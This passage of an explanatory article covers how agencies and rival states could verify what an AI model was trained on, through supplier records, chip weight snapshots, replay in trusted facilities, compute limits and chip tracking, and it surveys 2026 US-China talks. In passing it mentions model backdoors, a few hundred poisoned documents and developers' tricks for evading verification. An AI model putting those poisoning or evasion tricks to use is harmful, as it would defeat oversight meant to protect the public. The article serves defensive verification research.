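- A list of the contractors, data sellers and AI models that produced that data.
- A signed hardware report on the fine-tuning run, if the job fitted on one eight-GPU machine.
- The licences of the starting model and of every dataset that its developer declares.

The agency must take on trust nearly everything that happened before the starting model was released. The model's documentation may describe its pre-training data, but Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that nothing prevents a publisher from lying in it. The agency must also trust the supplier about who wrote the fine-tuning examples. The hardware report can show that the program loaded 20,000 answers, but not that customs officers wrote them.

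Refusing every model with undisclosed pre-training data would rule out most of the market. Jewitt and colleagues recommend treating the gap as a warning sign, and for sensitive work the agency could insist on a starting model such as Olmo 3, whose developers published their data. Other answers should end the negotiation:

- The supplier cannot or will not name the starting model.
- The hash matches no release by the developer that the supplier named. Attackers have uploaded models to Hugging Face under names that imitate well-known organisations.
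- The supplier has kept neither the data nor a hash for a recent fine-tuning run. Such datasets are usually small enough to store on a laptop, so cost is no excuse.
- The supplier registered the root only after the agency asked for it, or registered several for the same run and cannot explain the others.
- The starting model's licence forbids the agency's use. Jewitt and colleagues found an application that included a model licensed only for non-commercial use and gave no sign of the restriction.
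- The supplier refuses even a confidential inspection of the fine-tuning data. Trade secrecy is a reason to keep data from the public, but a weak reason to keep it from an inspector who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

The agency could also buy a second model from another developer and have its staff use each to check the other, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest. It should then compare the starting models' hashes, because two products fine-tuned from the same release could carry the same backdoor.

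## Checking a rival state's training run

When one state wants to know what another state's laboratory trained a model on, it does little good to refuse to buy the model or ask a court to punish the developer for lying, as a customs agency could with a supplier whose records it doubts. Neither side can trust the other's equipment or people. The rival government may have tampered with the developer's chips or software, and the verifier's inspectors or monitoring equipment could be there to spy. Both sides want to keep their data and weights secret. The developer may also have a government's money and hackers behind it, so it can afford forgeries that no company would pay for.

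### Weight snapshots and training transcripts

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit proposed a scheme that begins with chips recording the model's weights during training. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a piece of the weights, called a shard. At random moments, the chip's firmware copies its shard to the developer's own storage and logs a hash of it. If the moments were predictable, the developer could swap in innocent weights just before each copy.

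An inspector who later reads the hash can demand the matching shard and a training transcript, which explains how training produced it. The transcript contains the settings, the random seed, the data in the order the program used it, and checkpoints saved during training. The verifier then replays parts of the transcript.

Shavit defines a good checking procedure as one that takes the verifier at most J units of time, while a forger needs at least F units to turn the true transcript into a false one that would probably pass. Ideally, J is small and F is very large. But a transcript counts as false only if its data or settings differ from the real ones by more than a set amount, so a developer could leave 250 poisoned documents out of a transcript of billions and still fall below that threshold. Nobody has yet found a procedure that provably meets even this definition.

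The verifier can inspect a random sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose a run of about 10²⁵ operations takes 30 days on some 3,800 of a country's 100,000 chips. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of those 3,800 will hold at least one. A verifier who checks 63 of the country's chips at random then has a 90 per cent chance of finding a snapshot from the run.

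Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, would be enough for a worldwide stock of 10 million faster chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million chips, which would require about 470 inspectors under Shavit's other assumptions.

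The firmware can't reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so the verifier would have to exempt some chips. A chip maker could also help a developer in its own country disable the logging. Shavit expects physical inspections to reveal most hardware tampering, because it usually leaves damage, but inspections would not reveal a flaw the maker had designed into every chip.

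### What later studies would check

Three widely cited studies in this field cover much more than data. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions: whether the developer did what it declared, whether the declared work followed the rules, whether the declared chips did anything else, and whether the developer has undeclared chips. Data matters mainly to the first two questions, and the others are about computing power.

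They propose six layers of evidence, each of which should be able to answer all four questions on its own:

- security features built into the chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use, combined with replay
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

A verifier could use the sensors to find hidden work, since a data centre that draws more power than its declared training requires is probably doing something else as well.

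One proposal is for the developer to trace each document in a random sample of the training data to a public dataset, an outside supplier or the program that generated it. The verifier could also have an AI model read the sample, or check whether the mix of words looks normal. None of these tests is foolproof. For example, the developer could plant a coded message on the web, wait until a public dataset includes it, and then truthfully name that dataset as the source.

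A rival state could hide finished weights in the "data" and submit training code that copies them into the model. The verifier can prevent this by calculating the weight updates with its own code. Baker and colleagues think a verifier could check a rule that covers 90 per cent of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily one that covers all of it.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart set three goals: locating chips, confirming that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirming that a safety test used the right model. None of these goals involves checking what the model learned. Scher and Thiergart propose replaying declared work to account for the chips' time.

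*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is the most optimistic about technology. It assumes that developers can spread training across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty may still have to cover. Even so, it concludes that states could verify rules on data-centre computing after about five years of serious effort. This would require special monitoring hardware in each data centre and a separate data centre that both sides had verified.

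All three studies agree that the technical methods are not ready. Scher and Thiergart say most need years of research, but inspectors with physical access could often substitute for them. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could evade the chip-based and sensor-based layers until research makes substantial progress. They consider whistleblower programmes the quickest to set up, though they don't know how well these would work.

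### One inspection

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train a large model mainly on code for attacking computer systems. A Chinese laboratory is the developer and an American team is the verifier. An inspection could go like this:

1. **Declaration.** The laboratory declares a data centre with 100,000 chips and gives the serial number of each.
2. **Commitment.** Before training, it hashes its settings and its data in order. The chips' firmware logs the hash, which proves that the commitment came before any snapshot.
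3. **Selection.** Each month the Americans pick 63 serial numbers at random. The laboratory removes the storage drives from those servers and sends the servers to a neutral site, so no American has to enter the data centre.
4. **Inspection.** The inspectors check each serial number, look for tampering and read the logged hashes. The laboratory names the training run behind each hash and supplies a hash of the transcript.
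5. **Replay.** The laboratory brings the transcript into a facility that both sides trust. A program checks it against the earlier hashes, replays the steps before the snapshot and compares the result with the shard. Another program estimates how much of the data is attack code.
6. **Result.** Only a pass or a fail leaves the building.

In the trusted facility that Baker and colleagues describe, each side controls the safeguards against what it fears most. The verifier supplies and secures the computers so that it can trust the result. The developer guards the room around them, supervises the operators, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave, so that it can trust that its data stays inside. Scher and Thiergart call computing facilities that both sides trust "a tall order".

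The two sides also have to agree on the program that looks for attack code. The laboratory could disguise attack code to get past the program if allowed to study it in advance, but may otherwise fear that the program is being used to steal its secrets. Restricting the output to pass or fail limits how much any program could reveal, which makes a secret test easier to accept.

Suppose the replayed shard doesn't match the snapshot. The laboratory blames rounding differences between the two sides' chips or an unnoticed hardware error, while the Americans suspect an undeclared batch of data. They could replay the same steps on the laboratory's type of chip, but would then have to worry that its maker had added a way to fake the result. Replaying on several makes of chip would help, because the same fake is unlikely to work on all of them.

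If the mismatch remains, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier escalate gradually. It could ask for an explanation, investigate that run more closely, demand more intrusive checks, require a temporary shutdown of the data centre, and finally impose partial penalties. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do.

A long dispute could defeat the purpose of the agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development during which both countries keep adding chips. In the example, a country that broke the pause at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it broke the pause after two years, it would need less than six, because it would have more chips to train on. These figures come from assumed inputs and are not forecasts. If they are roughly right, monthly inspections would probably be fast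 enough, but a six-month argument over rounding might take too long.

### Limits on computing power or rules on data

Many proposals avoid these difficulties by limiting how much computing a developer may use instead of checking the training data. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted such an agreement, to be led by the United States and China. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²².

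The practical case for this approach is strong. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, points out that large computing clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Chips take up space and draw power, while a stolen dataset fits on a few disks. Some limits also need no access to secrets. For example, Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently join a large training run.

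Intrusive checks may also keep states from joining. Shavit cites arms control history as evidence that the strictest possible verification can make states less likely to comply. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a state. Training data is especially sensitive because it can include military files.

Supporters of data checks reply that a limit on computing can't distinguish a harmful model from a useful one. Shavit notes that the two need the same hardware and may differ only in their code and data. The smaller Olmo 3 model took roughly 2.5 × 10²³ operations to pre-train, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. Under the draft agreement, a laboratory could do a monitored run of that size on either helicopter manuals or attack code.

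The limit also has to fall as algorithms improve, which would gradually restrict more harmless work. Baker and colleagues add that a cap on operations may not cover what a government wants to prevent. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists training on agreed code and data among the claims states might want to prove.

No treaty has tested limits on computing or checks on training data, so the case for each rests mostly on argument. Limits on computing are enough if two states want to halt all large training runs, and the states could enforce these limits sooner than data checks. States that want to allow large runs for some purposes and not others need to know something about the data.

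Treaty rules should then cover large shares of the training data. If a treaty required attack code to make up less than 1 per cent of the documents, a laboratory well over that limit would be easy to catch. Even at exactly 1 per cent, a random sample of 500 documents would have a 99 per cent chance of including some attack code. A ban on all attack code would be nearly impossible to verify, because a random sample would probably miss a few documents, just as it would probably miss 250 poisoned ones.

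### Undeclared data centres

Even a perfect training transcript covers only the runs that the developer declares. A Chinese laboratory could pass every inspection at its declared data centre while another team trained a prohibited model elsewhere.

Koopmanschap and Barten think this part of verification is the most likely to fail. Of the 20.2 million chips, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Many of the rest can probably be traced too, but about a million could remain unaccounted for. The researchers also examined how easily an outsider could find a data centre of a given size, measured in NVIDIA H100 equivalents. The last column of the table uses Shavit's figure for the H100's top speed, which real training runs don't reach.

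| Chips | Power | What an outsider could see | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-cooling plant, unusual for the building's size | 12 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 4 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 3 years |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. These results apply only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which is enough for a very large training run.

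Scher and Thiergart argue that tracking chips from the factory should work better than searching for buildings, because so few factories can make the chips. Shavit proposes an international directory of chip owners, with the last recorded owner responsible for any chip that goes missing. States could practise tracking chips by enforcing export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses video inspections and a location test based on response time. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from elsewhere. Tracking would also miss chips that have already disappeared.

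Intelligence agencies would have to fill the remaining gap by providing a location, or at least enough evidence to justify an inspection, such as missing chips, unexplained power use, or engineers who have stopped publishing and moved to the same town. To show that a data rule had been broken, they would also need to learn what data the developers were training on. Satellites can't see this, but a whistleblower who prepared the data could reveal it.

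Baker and colleagues suggest confidentially showing employees some of what their employer has declared, so they can spot lies. Regular private meetings with inspectors would make it harder for a government to silence them, and rewards could encourage them to speak. Large projects employ many potential witnesses; Google DeepMind, for example, listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models. But a government could assign a small, closely watched team to a secret site, and that team can shrink as AI takes over more of the work.

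### Nuclear and chemical inspections

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, since the same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or a bomb, but they can measure what the centrifuges produce. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors told missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). No instrument can do the same for a model's weights. Uranium is also hard to copy, whereas a laboratory can copy a dataset in hours without leaving a trace on the original.

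*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes chemical weapons control as a closer parallel. The chemical weapons treaty includes site inspections and controls ingredients as well as weapons, much as an AI agreement could control chips. The paper also warns against expecting too much of an "IAEA for AI". The IAEA works with the consent of its members and can't enforce its findings alone. Baker and colleagues point out that it has also often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

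### Official talks in 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but have announced nothing like the inspection described above. The talks grew out of a summit in Beijing in May. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Beijing had announced the new dialogue but Washington had issued no matching statement. It predicted disagreements over access and verification.

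Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that on 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Within a week, both governments had announced a channel for such incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not mention inspections, chips or training data.

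Donald Trump and Xi Jinping later agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how this would work.

Researchers have gone further than the governments. The think tank IFP recommends that Washington use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. It cites a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. On 24 November, a group that included Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which compares verification through oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure, and discusses how the two countries could jointly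 develop methods both would trust.
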